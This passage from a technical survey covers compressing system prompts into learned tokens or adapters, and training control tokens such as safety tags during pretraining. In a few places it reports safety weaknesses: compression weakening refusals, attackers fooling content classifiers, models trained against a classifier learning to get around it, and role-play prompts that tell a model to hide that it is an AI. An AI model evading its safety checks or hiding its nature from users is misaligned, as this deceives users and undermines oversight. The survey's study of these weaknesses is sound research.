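| Math, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 82.0 | 2.5 | 74.2 | 81.7 | 99.7 |
| Math, Qwen3 4B | 70.0 | 82.4 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 100.9 |

Dong and colleagues report an average of 98.9 percent for the last column, but they seem to have inverted the division in the last row, where they print 99.1. Correcting that row raises the average to 99.1 percent. Both averages somewhat overstate the token's effect because they include what the model can do with no prompt.

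The role-play scores also depend on which model is the judge. When a Qwen model replaced GPT-4o, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but on the 8-billion-parameter Llama the token scored 73.1 against 84.0 for the full prompt. That is 87 percent of the full prompt's score, compared with 95 percent under GPT-4o. A win rate also shows little about individual rules. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the token preserves the role-play prompts' rule never to reveal that the model is an AI, but they don't report how often it does.

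### Why reproducing the text is not enough

Dong and colleagues trained tokens with different combinations of objectives to see which parts of the method matter. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Training objective | Role-play | Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (no prompt, no token) | 39.6 | 64.0 |
| Reproduce the prompt directly (memory token) | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Reproduce the prompt with the reconstruction token | 24.8 | 19.0 |
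| Distillation only | 53.6 | 66.9 |
| Distillation and direct reproduction | 53.6 | 59.2 |
| Distillation and reproduction with the reconstruction token | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| None (full prompt) | 69.2 | 70.6 |

Reproduction alone, with or without the reconstruction token, is worse than having no prompt. The memory token made the smallest model repeat phrases such as "your response to your response".

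Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, traced the cause of this damage. They trained vectors to reproduce the opening text of test questions perfectly, then placed each vector in front of that same text, so the model still had all the information it needed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while a random vector in its place did little harm. Blocking the model's attention to the trained vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but ruined the reproduction of the text. Blocking it in the late layers changed little. The early processing that unpacks the stored text therefore also interferes with how the model reads everything else.

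Distillation corrects for this by training the token on replies to users, but direct reproduction can still pull it toward a bad solution. On mathematics with the smallest model, five runs that combined distillation with direct reproduction and differed only in their random seeds scored 6.98, 7.20, 19.03, 34.95 and 41.09. With the reconstruction token, all five runs scored between 42.68 and 43.14. Dong and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction token keeps b from collapsing into a memory token. Tarasov and colleagues found that very different vectors, nearly at right angles to each other, can reproduce the same text equally well, which may explain why the seed mattered so much. The reproduction loss does not distinguish between these vectors, so chance may determine which one a run reaches and whether it is useful for answering questions. Because one good run could be luck, a recipe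 should be tested with several seeds before a developer trusts it.

Giving the soft prompt more tokens did not close the gap either. Its average role-play score fell from 45.1 with 1 token to 34.3 with 4 and 27.6 with 16, while its mathematics average rose slightly, from 61.0 to 61.5 and then 65.1. A larger soft prompt can more easily pick up superficial patterns in the reference answers, and some of the role-play prompts made the model offer unrequested multiple-choice options. The amount of data may explain why mathematics was different, since the training sets ranged from about 100 to 7,000 queries and mathematics was probably at the upper end.

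This comparison does not show that one distilled token is as good as several, because Dong and colleagues never trained 4 or 16 tokens with their own loss. In Wingate and colleagues' experiments, every increase in length brought the model closer to the prompted one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found a small gain from length in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They trained soft prompts to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself that had been further trained in mathematics. A soft prompt of 32 vectors recovered 90.0 percent of that version's improvement, and one of 256 recovered 93.1 percent.

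### When the training pays for itself

Dong and colleagues found that 100 to 180 user queries are enough to train a good token. They put the cost at 3,894.5 TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. A request takes 9.4 TFLOPs with the full prompt and 1.3 with the token, so the training pays for itself after

3,894.5 / (9.4 − 1.3) = 3,894.5 / 8.1 ≈ 481 requests

A busy support assistant would handle that many requests within a day. But this calculation leaves out the compute needed to train the reconstruction token. Two training passes over a gigabyte of text on a model with 3 billion parameters take roughly ten million TFLOPs. The compressed prompt would save that much only after more than a million requests. The developer trains the reconstruction token once per model, though, and can reuse it for every prompt compressed for that model.

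The break-even point of 481 requests also assumes a server without prefix caching. With caching, it would be far higher. The speed measurements assume no caching either. On an A100 GPU, replacing the mathematics prompt cut the wait for the first token from 90 to 40 milliseconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With the much shorter role-play prompts, the wait fell by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

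### A production system at four to one

Shopify's measurements are more useful on this point because the company combines compression with prefix caching. It compressed a 6,000-token prompt into 1,500 learned tokens for an agent in its assistant Sidekick that works with GraphQL, a language for requesting data. Shopify calls these gist tokens, but they are an ordinary soft prompt, trained for this one text with the same loss that Wingate and colleagues used and no reconstruction objective.

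Shopify starts from the prompt instead of the random vector that Dong and colleagues use. It cuts the text into chunks of four tokens and sets each learned vector to the average of one chunk's embeddings, which made the loss at the start of training seven times smaller. However, a lower starting loss may not lead to a better final result. Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSkill*, tried 32 vectors that were all averages of an instruction text's embeddings. With these vectors, the model solved 0.8 percent of a set of advanced mathematics problems before training and 59.7 percent after. When the vectors started as the text's first 32 tokens, it reached 50.0 percent after training.

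Shopify then had an automated search propose settings, train the vectors and test the result. In these tests, quality began to fall beyond a ratio of 4:1. A larger and more varied set of training examples closed the remaining gap at 4:1. Averaging the loss per response token made the model hallucinate, while averaging it over the batch gave long responses more influence and produced stable vectors. Shopify cut a training run from 30 hours to six by computing the teacher's probabilities and tokenizing the text in advance.

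In load tests at 350 requests per minute, the median wait for the first token fell from 438 to 354 milliseconds, and the median time for a complete reply fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds. Of the 2.6 seconds saved, less than 0.1 seconds came before the first token. The rest came during generation, which prefix caching does not speed up. Throughput rose by 16 percent, so Shopify could serve the agent with 14 percent fewer GPUs.

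There is less evidence on quality. Shopify reports that the agent's predictions did not get worse, but neither its own account nor InfoQ's *Shopify Introduces Gisting* (2026) gives any scores. Shopify also describes a further step that trains the model's weights and the learned tokens together on new data, after which removing the tokens no longer restores the original model.

### Why the ratios differ so much

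*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, which is more text than Shopify's whole prompt. Shopify's 4:1 limit must therefore come from what the model can use or how Shopify trained the vectors, rather than from how much the vectors can store.

Part of the difference is that the 3,000:1 figure comes from a separate test, in which models continued dialogues from the Harry Potter novels with up to six sample dialogues in the prompt. The score was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real dialogue better. A token that replaced four samples, or about 3,000 prompt tokens, scored 18.2, but Dong and colleagues give no score for the full prompt at that length. With two samples, the full prompt scored 26.1 and the token 20.3. A faithful copy of the prompt would not beat it by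 that much, so the token probably also encodes information about the dialogues from its training. The highest ratio for which they also report a full-prompt score is about 1,600:1, on grade-school mathematics, where the prompt raises the models' scores by only seven points on average.

Dong and colleagues fixed the length at one token and measured how much quality remained, while Shopify looked for the highest compression ratio with no loss of quality. By Shopify's standard, the drop from 69.3 to 66.2 on the larger Llama might have counted as a failure.

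The kind of task probably matters more. A persona or a way of laying out calculations affects every reply in much the same way, like the themes that survived in Wingate and colleagues' test, and a role-play answer can lose several details of the persona and still win its comparison. Shopify has not published its prompt, but a GraphQL agent presumably needs many separate facts about which data exist and how to request them. Each fact matters only in some requests, and a single wrong field name can make a query fail.

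Other studies support this explanation, though none tests it directly. Tao and colleagues replaced written instructions for three question-answering tasks with 32 learned tokens, at compression ratios from 13:1 to 64:1. The tokens beat the text on two of the tasks and came within a point of it on the third, and adding more tokens brought no consistent gain. On spreadsheet tasks that take many steps, however, the model succeeded 52.5 percent of the time with the text, 39.6 percent with no instructions, and 28.2 percent with the learned tokens. Tao and colleagues trained their tokens on correct answers and successful runs rather than distilling them from the prompt, which may partly explain the low success rate.

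Jiang and Wang (2026) partly separated these two influences in *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, using eight learned tokens on the same spreadsheet benchmark. They compared the model's probabilities with and without the written instructions at every position in 61 successful runs, and found that a tenth of the positions accounted for 96 percent of the instructions' positive effect. They then trained the learned tokens to match the prompted model at those positions and the unprompted model elsewhere.

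| Method | One soft prompt for all 280 tasks | A separate soft prompt for each of 61 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 34.6 | 42.6 |
| Written instructions | 42.1 | 52.5 |
| Tao and colleagues' method | 30.4 | 45.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 38.2 | 49.2 |
| Jiang and Wang's method | 36.8 | 57.4 |

The training method matters, since both forms of distillation did better than imitation of whole runs. But eight shared tokens did not match the text under any method. When each task had its own eight tokens, Jiang and Wang's method did better than the text. This is weak evidence that the number of tokens a prompt needs depends on how many different things it requires, because the tokens appear to have been trained on solutions to the same 61 tasks.

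Methods that have to preserve many facts use far more space. *Cartridges* (2025) distills long documents into a trained key-value cache of 128 to 8,192 positions. Its results also support using distillation, which raised accuracy on one benchmark by 3.7 points over the alternative with the same amount of training data.

Still, some of the difference between the 4:1 and 3,000:1 compression ratios may come from the training method rather than the prompt. Shopify trained without a reconstruction token, and in Dong and colleagues' tests, leaving it out lowered role-play scores by 15 points. Nobody has trained Dong and colleagues' token on Shopify's prompt or compressed a role-play prompt with Shopify's method.

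These findings suggest that different parts of the support assistant's prompt need different numbers of learned tokens. The rules on language and length shape every reply and may fit into a few. The product background consists of separate facts and will probably need many more, and the price rule is at risk of being lost because it so rarely applies. Wingate and colleagues, who had some success in combining compressed prompts with each other, suggest also combining them with written text. The shop could compress the background and the sample replies and keep its five rules as text, which would take perhaps 100 tokens and let people still read and edit the rules. The developer would have to test whether the model follows the written rules as well next to learned tokens as it did next to the full text.

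Changing the compressed part would still require a new training run. That is little work for a single assistant whose product range changes a few times a year. A company that runs assistants for thousands of shops, each with its own prompt, would have to train thousands of soft prompts and retrain each one whenever the text it compresses changes.

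## Training a compressor for prompts it has not seen

A company that runs assistants for thousands of shops could avoid thousands of training runs by using a general compressor. The compressor's developers train it once on many different prompts, and it then compresses any new prompt in a single pass. When a shop edits its prompt, the company only has to run the compressor again, which usually takes less than a second. But the training doesn't include that shop's prompt, so it doesn't test whether compression preserves the shop's five rules.

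The loss averages over prompts as well as messages. Mu and colleagues write it as

loss = average over t and x of D( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) )

where t is a prompt, x a message and G(t) the compressed prompt. A low average can now hide failures in two ways, because a rule may matter for few messages and may also resemble few rules in the training prompts.

### Gist tokens

In 2023, Mu and colleagues used the language model itself as the compressor. They placed copies of a new token, the gist token, between the instruction and the user's input, and changed the attention mask so that tokens after the gist tokens could not attend to tokens before them. For example, if two gist tokens separate the instruction "Translate French" from the input "The cat", the tokens in "The cat" can attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction.

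| Token | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| Translate | Translate |
| French | Translate, French |
| Gist 1 | Translate, French, Gist 1 |
| Gist 2 | Translate, French, Gist 1, Gist 2 |
| The | Gist 1, Gist 2, The |
| cat | Gist 1, Gist 2, The, cat |

With an ordinary mask, "The" and "cat" could also attend to "Translate" and "French". Here neither they nor the words of the reply can do so in any layer, so the instruction can affect the reply only through the gist tokens. If the activations at those tokens contain nothing about French, the model has no information that the task is translation, so training on correct replies leads it to store the instruction there. Afterwards the server can delete the instruction and keep only the keys and values at the gist tokens. The gist token's embedding is the same for every prompt and only these activations differ, so a compressed prompt is a short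 piece of cache rather than a new input vector.

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL this way on 130,321 examples with about 105,000 different instructions. They used the ordinary next-token loss on replies from GPT-3 models, so training took no more compute than standard instruction tuning. One gist token worked about as well as two, five or ten. Their compression ratio of 26:1 comes from hand-written test instructions that average 26 tokens, each compressed into one token, and the shop's prompt is almost 80 times as long as that average.

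To judge quality, they trained a second copy of each model without the changed mask and had ChatGPT choose between the two models' replies. A win rate of 50 percent means compression did not reduce quality. A third copy, which was never given the instructions, shows how well the models could do by guessing.

| Test instructions | LLaMA, no instruction | LLaMA, one gist token | FLAN-T5, no instruction | FLAN-T5, one gist token |
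|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, with new inputs | 31.5 | 48.6 | 29.7 | 50.8 |
| New, from the same source | 25.4 | 49.7 | 25.6 | 46.2 |
| New, hand-written | 22.2 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 42.5 |

On the hand-written instructions, the gist token recovered 85 percent of the prompt's effect for LLaMA and 63 percent for FLAN-T5. Human judges compared replies made with the gist token and with the full prompt on 100 of these instructions. The gist token's win rate was 52.3 percent for LLaMA and 40.6 percent for FLAN-T5. These rates were close to those from ChatGPT's judgments of the same examples, though the human judges often disagreed.

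Mu and colleagues also show two kinds of failure. In one, the instruction asked the model to choose a news category from a list, and the compressed version answered "Culture" where the list had "Arts & Culture". In the other, the model repeated one command for hundreds of tokens instead of writing a short LaTeX example. The first failure is more worrying for the shop, because its 120-word limit must also survive compression exactly. Mu and colleagues urge developers to check whether gist tokens are safe enough for their purpose before deploying them.

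Compared with caching the full instruction, gist tokens made LLaMA only 1 percent faster, because reading a 26-token cache already takes little time. Their main advantage is that a server can store 26 times as many compressed prompts as full ones in the same memory.

A later test suggests that gist tokens preserve the kind of task a text describes better than the facts it contains. In *Say More with Less*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained gist tokens on smaller FLAN-T5 models and tested instructions and passages separately. With the larger model, the score on one set of new instructions was 18.4 without the instruction, 29.4 with gist tokens and 32.3 with the full text, so gist tokens recovered 79 percent of the full text's gain. On trivia questions with retrieved passages, accuracy was 19.0 percent without the passages, 19.1 percent with gist tokens and 67.1 percent with the full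 text.

Li and colleagues' own compressor reached 57.3 percent on the trivia questions. It is a separate encoder, trained with a KL loss while the language model stays fixed. But it takes the user's question as input along with the passages, so it can select the information relevant to that question. It would have to compress the shop's prompt again for every message, so the shop could not prepare the compressed prompt in advance.

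### Encoders for an unchanged model

Gist tokens work only in a model fine-tuned to use them. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains an encoder to compress the text and leaves the model that answers unchanged. The encoder is a copy of that model with a LoRA adapter. It reads a text followed by k memory tokens, and its outputs at those k positions, called memory slots, replace the text in the unchanged model's input.

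Training starts with two objectives. One is a reconstruction loss like that of Dong and colleagues, except that the model has to reproduce the text from the slots m₁ to m_k instead of a single token. The other trains it to continue the text with the words o that originally followed it:

loss_cont = −Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | m₁…m_k, o₁…oⱼ₋₁)

Both losses train the encoder's adapter and the memory tokens, and weighting the two losses about equally worked best. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on 240,000 requests about passages, such as questions about their content, so that the slots would help the model respond to requests as well as reproduce the passages.

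The compressor was tested on passages of about 512 tokens. GPT-4 compared Llama-2-7b-chat's replies given the slots with its replies given the full passage.

| Compression ratio | Slots better | Tie | Full passage better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 22.0% | 55.8% | 22.2% |
| 4:1 | 19.6% | 35.0% | 45.4% |
| 8:1 | 13.6% | 34.8% | 51.6% |

At 2:1 the slots were as good as the text, but at 4:1 they lost more than twice as often as they won. Yet before fine-tuning, an encoder for Llama-2-7b could reproduce such passages almost perfectly at 4:1, scoring 99.5 out of 100 for overlap with the original. Being able to reproduce a text is a poor guide to how well the model can use it, as was also the case with Dong and colleagues' memory tokens.

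The text must also be predictable to be reproduced well. On random tokens, the overlap score fell from 99.3 to 0.2. Errors in ordinary text tended to be paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". A paraphrase of the rule about angry customers would do little harm, but product codes and internal prices must be reproduced exactly and are hard to predict from context.

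Several later compressors vary this design. According to *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026), xRAG relies mainly on distillation and trains only a small bridge between the encoder and the model, while COCOM also fine-tunes the model that reads the compressed text. The PCC paper examines how compression scales across ratios. Dong and colleagues compared PCC and the In-context Autoencoder with their own single token, using worked examples for grade-school mathematics. Without any examples, the model's accuracy was 64.6 percent.

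| Method | Ratio | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1:1 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| In-context Autoencoder | 4:1 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| PCC | 4:1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| PCC | 16:1 | 71.9 | 66.2 |
| Single token trained for the prompt | about 750:1 and 1,500:1 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

More examples helped the model when it read them as text but hurt it when it read them through an encoder. With eight examples, PCC was barely better than no examples, and the In-context Autoencoder was far worse. The single token had an advantage because Dong and colleagues trained it on questions from the same benchmark. On the Harry Potter dialogues, PCC at 4:1 matched the token with two sample dialogues and did slightly better with one (a perplexity of 20.1 against 21.6). Dong and colleagues did not include either encoder in their role-play tests, the part of their study closest to a behavioral prompt.

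How well a compressor handles "unseen" prompts also depends on how new they are. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, compressed short instructions such as "Given a country, return its capital" into one vector. A small network gives each token's activation hᵢ in a middle layer a weight wᵢ, and the weighted sum

v = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

replaces the activation of a placeholder token in an early layer. Ardoin and colleagues trained the network on eight types of task. When they reworded the instructions for those tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 85.4 percent right with the vector and 86.9 percent with the text. On three new types of task it got 63.0 percent with the vector, 95.0 with the text and 18.5 with neither, so the vector recovered only 58 percent of the instruction's effect. Before relying on a general compressor, the shop's developer should therefore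 ask whether its training included rules like the shop's own, and not only whether the exact prompt is new.

### Generating an adapter from a text

Other general compressors turn a prompt into weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a text into a LoRA adapter that has the effect of distilling that text into the model. The unchanged model first reads the text. The hypernetwork then attends to the activations in each layer and produces the two thin matrices of a rank-8 adapter for each layer.

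The loss is the context distillation loss averaged over many texts, but training changes only the hypernetwork, which has 309 million parameters. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts, most with ten generated questions each. Training took five days on eight H200 GPUs for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached about 82 percent of the score it got with the passage in its input. On a sample of 100 of these questions, Charakorn and colleagues also compared the hypernetwork with ordinary context distillation of each passage.

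| Method | Share of full-text score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated adapter | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 51% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65% | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

The last row is only a reference point, since nobody knows a user's question in advance. The generated adapter beat separate distillation because its training covered millions of questions, while each distillation run had at most 100. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake it with hundreds or thousands of questions per text. A developer could easily manage that many for a single prompt that stays in use for months.

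Their adapters also changed how the model answered unrelated questions. In one test, they replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the usual questions. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence as text, 0.211 after ordinary distillation and 0.096 with the generated adapter. They suggest that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the text it had read, because all its training questions were. It would be a problem for a support assistant if an adapter made from its rules worsened answers that have nothing to do with those rules.

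Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, found much less harm of this kind. They built a larger generator called CLIK, which produces the weights for all layers together, and retrained Doc-to-LoRA on their own data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When either method made adapters from unrelated passages, the model kept about 96 percent of its accuracy on general-knowledge questions. A one-sentence prompt may be an unusually hard case for a hypernetwork trained on passages.

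Zhong and colleagues found a different weakness when they added an instruction to the model's input to output only the answer. On SQuAD, the replies with retrained Doc-to-LoRA adapters contained 79 percent of the words in the reference answers, but only 20 percent of the words in the replies appeared in those answers. When the model had the full passage as text instead, 67 percent did. The adapters thus supplied the facts but made the model worse at following an instruction that was still in its input. This may be because Zhong and colleagues' training data had long answers and no instructions about format, while Charakorn and colleagues' data included many requests for brief answers. A shop that compresses its product background into an adapter and keeps its rules as text should therefore test those rules again with the adapter loaded.

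CLIK did better, with 39 percent of its words in the reference answers. Its average score on six benchmarks, which combines the two measures, was 30.0. The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored 13.6, the model without any context 16.8, and the model with the full text 50.4. Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that contradict well-known facts, such as the location of a famous landmark. The model followed the passage 85 percent of the time when it had the text, 56 percent with CLIK and 38 percent with Doc-to-LoRA. This matters for behavioral prompts because many rules, such as not giving legal advice, require the model to depart from its default behavior.

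Contradictions within a text also cause problems. In *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) added corrections to the end of documents and found that adapters from Doc-to-LoRA often led the model to give the outdated answer. The correct token was usually still among the model's most probable choices, ranking first 46 percent of the time and in the top five 72 percent of the time. If the shop raises its word limit to 150, it should change the number in the prompt and generate a new adapter, not add a note that the old limit no longer applies.

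### Facts and behavior

Almost all of these tests of encoders and adapter generators concern facts. The In-context Autoencoder's test set consists of requests about passages, and the main benchmarks for Doc-to-LoRA, CLIK and Shi and colleagues' method require information from documents. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for their method but did not test any.

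One side experiment comes closer. They turned the question into an adapter and left the passage as text. The replies contained much of the correct answer, with a recall of 0.59 against 0.19 when the model had no passage, but precision was only 0.04. In the examples they print, the text turned into the adapter included an instruction to output only the answer, but the model responded in full sentences. The adapter seems to have preserved the topic of the question but lost the instruction on how to answer it.

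Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test general compressors on behavioral instructions. The nearest work concerns agent skills, which are written instructions for a type of task. *LatentSkill* (2026) generates adapters from these skills and studies how scaling an adapter changes the strength of the behavior. It also describes Parametric Skills, a similar method for software engineering. In *vSFT* (2026), a generator updates an agent's weights after a supervisor comments on the agent's work. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) adapts a model to its user, but from example texts instead of written rules. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that encoder-based compression substantially weakens refusals of harmful requests.

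Skills mostly explain how to do something, while the shop's rules mostly set limits, and some of them apply to only a few customers. Mu and colleagues' test is still among the most direct evidence on instructions, but its prompts were short, and it scored whole replies rather than separate rules. A developer who wants to use a general compressor for a behavioral prompt will therefore have to test each rule.

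### When to use which

When a single prompt serves millions of requests, training on that prompt is better than using a general compressor. The training cost per request is small, and the developer can add training queries for the rules most likely to be lost, such as the one about internal prices. With a general compressor, the developer can do this only by training it further.

The case for a general compressor is stronger when there are more prompts and they change sooner. Doc-to-LoRA's training took 960 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate the data. In that time, the same hardware could have distilled about 5,500 passages separately on 100 questions each, at 631 seconds per passage. CLIK took 39,100 GPU-hours. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork also works for only one model, so the company would have to train it again after switching models. The company can skip this training if somebody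 has already published a compressor for its model. Ten minutes of separate training would be too slow for a prompt that exists for only one conversation.

Each prompt must also be long enough and used often enough to justify compressing it. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on texts of 2,048 tokens, CLIK took 427 milliseconds to produce an adapter, while ordinary prefill took 182. After that, the wait for the first token was nearly the same with the adapter (3.5 milliseconds) as with prefix caching (3.7). The adapters increased output from 5,200 to 8,300 tokens per second in a batch of 32 requests with 32 different texts. Each adapter takes up as much memory as the cache for 288 tokens, so it saves no memory on a shorter prompt. A variant that generates only part of the adapter takes up as much as the cache for 20 tokens, but its average score falls from 30.0 to 26.4.

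The company with thousands of shops fits this pattern because its server handles many different prompts at once, each about 2,000 tokens long. Charakorn and colleagues suggest using a generated adapter as the starting point for ordinary distillation, so the company could also generate adapters for all its shops and then train only the busiest shops' adapters further.

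## Training control tokens in from the start

The methods described so far start from a written prompt and succeed if the model behaves as it would with that prompt in place. A control token gets its meaning from labels on the training text instead, so a tester has no prompted model to compare against and can't calculate how much of a prompt's effect the token keeps. The tester can only measure how often the model still produces the unwanted text. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have a token for one shop's wholesale prices, but it could have one for politeness, which the shop could use alongside its own written rules.

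### Conditional training

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model trained on documents that each began with a code for their source. Quark (2022) instead labels text by quality, after pretraining.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels to keep unwanted content out of a model's output. They cut each training document into segments, which were sentences or lines of code. An automatic scorer R then rated every segment, and a threshold t determined its token:

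cᵢ = "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t, otherwise "bad"

They put each token in front of its segment and trained the model on the combined sequence with the usual next-token loss:

loss = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Korbak and colleagues labeled segments of the training text with "good" or "bad" tokens, then started the input with "good" to generate text. They found that labeling segments worked substantially better than labeling whole documents. If a polite support chat contains one rude sentence, only that sentence gets the "bad" token, and the model can learn from the rest as usual. The model also learns to predict the "bad" segments, but it associates them with a token that the developer will not supply.

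The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and write Python code that follows the standard style guide. On the first task, the average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training.

An alternative to conditional training is to filter out low-scoring documents. Filtering was the best or second-best method at avoiding unwanted content, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But on personal information and Python style it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, and Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by closeness to GPT-3. Three other methods, which penalize low-scoring segments or give them less weight, were less consistent.

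Conditional training reduced performance on language tasks very little. The model was slightly more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage than after ordinary training, and it scored about the same on a set of language-understanding tasks. Performance fell more on programming problems, where filtering and two of the other methods did as well as conditional training or better. The model's output also became somewhat less varied.

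Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the labels could be added later in training. They trained models without labels on the first 50 or 90 percent of the data and with labels on the rest. On personal information, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth (lower is better). Ten rounds of adversarial prompts raised the score of the model with labels throughout only to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

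In a forum post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning good behavior from the start is easier than forgetting bad behavior later, though they say they have no strong evidence for this. The model trained with labels throughout saw two to ten times as much labeled text as the others, so the experiment does not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more feedback. The fine-tuning in this comparison was also supervised, so the experiment provides little evidence about preference fine-tuning as AI companies practice it. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning too, but left it out because the results were not competitive. They expect conditional training to need more data than reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce a usable assistant, and see it as a way to reduce how much of that fine-tuning is needed.

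### Many labels, and how to switch them

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, proposed extending the method from two labels to many. Classifiers would mark the training text for deceit, criminality, power-seeking, sexual content and a range of emotions, and some labels would describe a whole document, for example as fiction or research. Each label would have an opening and a closing tag, so that a passage could carry several labels at once. The proposal does not test whether a model can handle tags composed in this nested way.

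During generation, the serving software would control which tags the model can produce. It would start the reply after an opening "good" tag, then set the probability of the closing tag and of any opening "bad" tag to zero at every step. For a customer-service bot, it would ban the "angry" and "rude" tags no matter what the customer wrote. It could also lower a tag's probability without banning it, or change the settings halfway through a reply. The software could record a probability before setting it to zero, so that a sudden rise for the "deceit" tag would warn the operator that something in the conversation was pushing the model toward deceit.

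Banning a tag only works if the model reliably opens that tag before producing the behavior, because the ban doesn't block the words that usually follow the tag. Wherever the classifier missed a rude sentence, the model trains on rudeness without a tag.

Dearnaley lists further difficulties. Somebody has to divide bad behavior into a manageable number of categories, and a superintelligent system might invent new ones. Carefully chosen text can fool classifiers, so skilled attackers would probably still get through. A yes-or-no tag can't capture degrees of something like anger, although tags for different intensities would help. Changing a tag means pretraining the model again, so he suggests testing new tags by fine-tuning first.

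In the comments, readers objected that a "bad" token makes bad behavior easy to call up, so a software bug or a leak of the weights could turn a well-behaved model into a thoroughly harmful one. Dearnaley agreed that publishing the weights of a model with a "criminality" tag would be unwise. He suggested first distilling it into a model with the tag permanently off, though the new model would be worse at writing crime fiction. He would keep the switchable version for testing other safety measures in a closed environment. Filtering partly avoids the problem because it leaves no token that stands for the removed text.

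Another reader pointed out that a model unable to produce "bad" text could not explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. In response, Dearnaley proposed tagging only text that does the bad thing, not text that discusses it. A sentence that reports a lie, for example, would get no "deceit" tag. This makes classification harder, because the classifier has to distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one.

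A third asked why not just classify the model's output and train against bad results. Dearnaley would do both, but he sees an advantage in labeling old human text, because its writers were not trying to fool the classifier. A model trained against a classifier may learn to get around it.

One commenter also linked the proposal to prompt compression. A developer could run a model with a long prompt, label the resulting text with a new token, and train on the labeled text so that the token stands for the prompt. The commenter knew of no attempt to do this at any notable scale. The token would again be based on a written prompt, so a tester could check it against that prompt rule by rule.

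### Tagging only the unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" on models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, and a corpus of 600 billion tokens. When a classifier judged a passage unsafe, they inserted copies of the tag at random places in it, amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. Rates of 3 and 10 percent gave worse results. They left safe text untagged and had no "good" token.

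The tag is not part of the input at generation either. The model has learned that it can turn up at any point in unsafe text but not in safe text, so the probability it gives to the tag serves as a built-in safety classifier. Maini and colleagues use this in a procedure called Safe Beam Search, which keeps several candidate replies going at once. At each step it

1. extends every candidate by several possible next tokens,
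2. computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extension,
3. discards the half with the highest probabilities, and
4. keeps the most likely of the rest.

Generation becomes slower, because the model has to evaluate many continuations for each token it keeps. The procedure also always discards half of the candidates, so it compares them only with each other, and some survive even if all of them are unsafe.

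Maini and colleagues also changed the training text. They had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with explanations of the harm, turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and write educational texts about the ethics involved. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after each model was trained for safety and then fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

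| Pretraining | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics texts | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the results worse, perhaps because the model never saw the kind of request it should refuse. The new texts account for 18.8 points of the improvement, and the tags and the search together account for 11.6. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) only adds synthetic text, with no new algorithm or architecture. This is simpler, but it gives the operator no token to supply or monitor.

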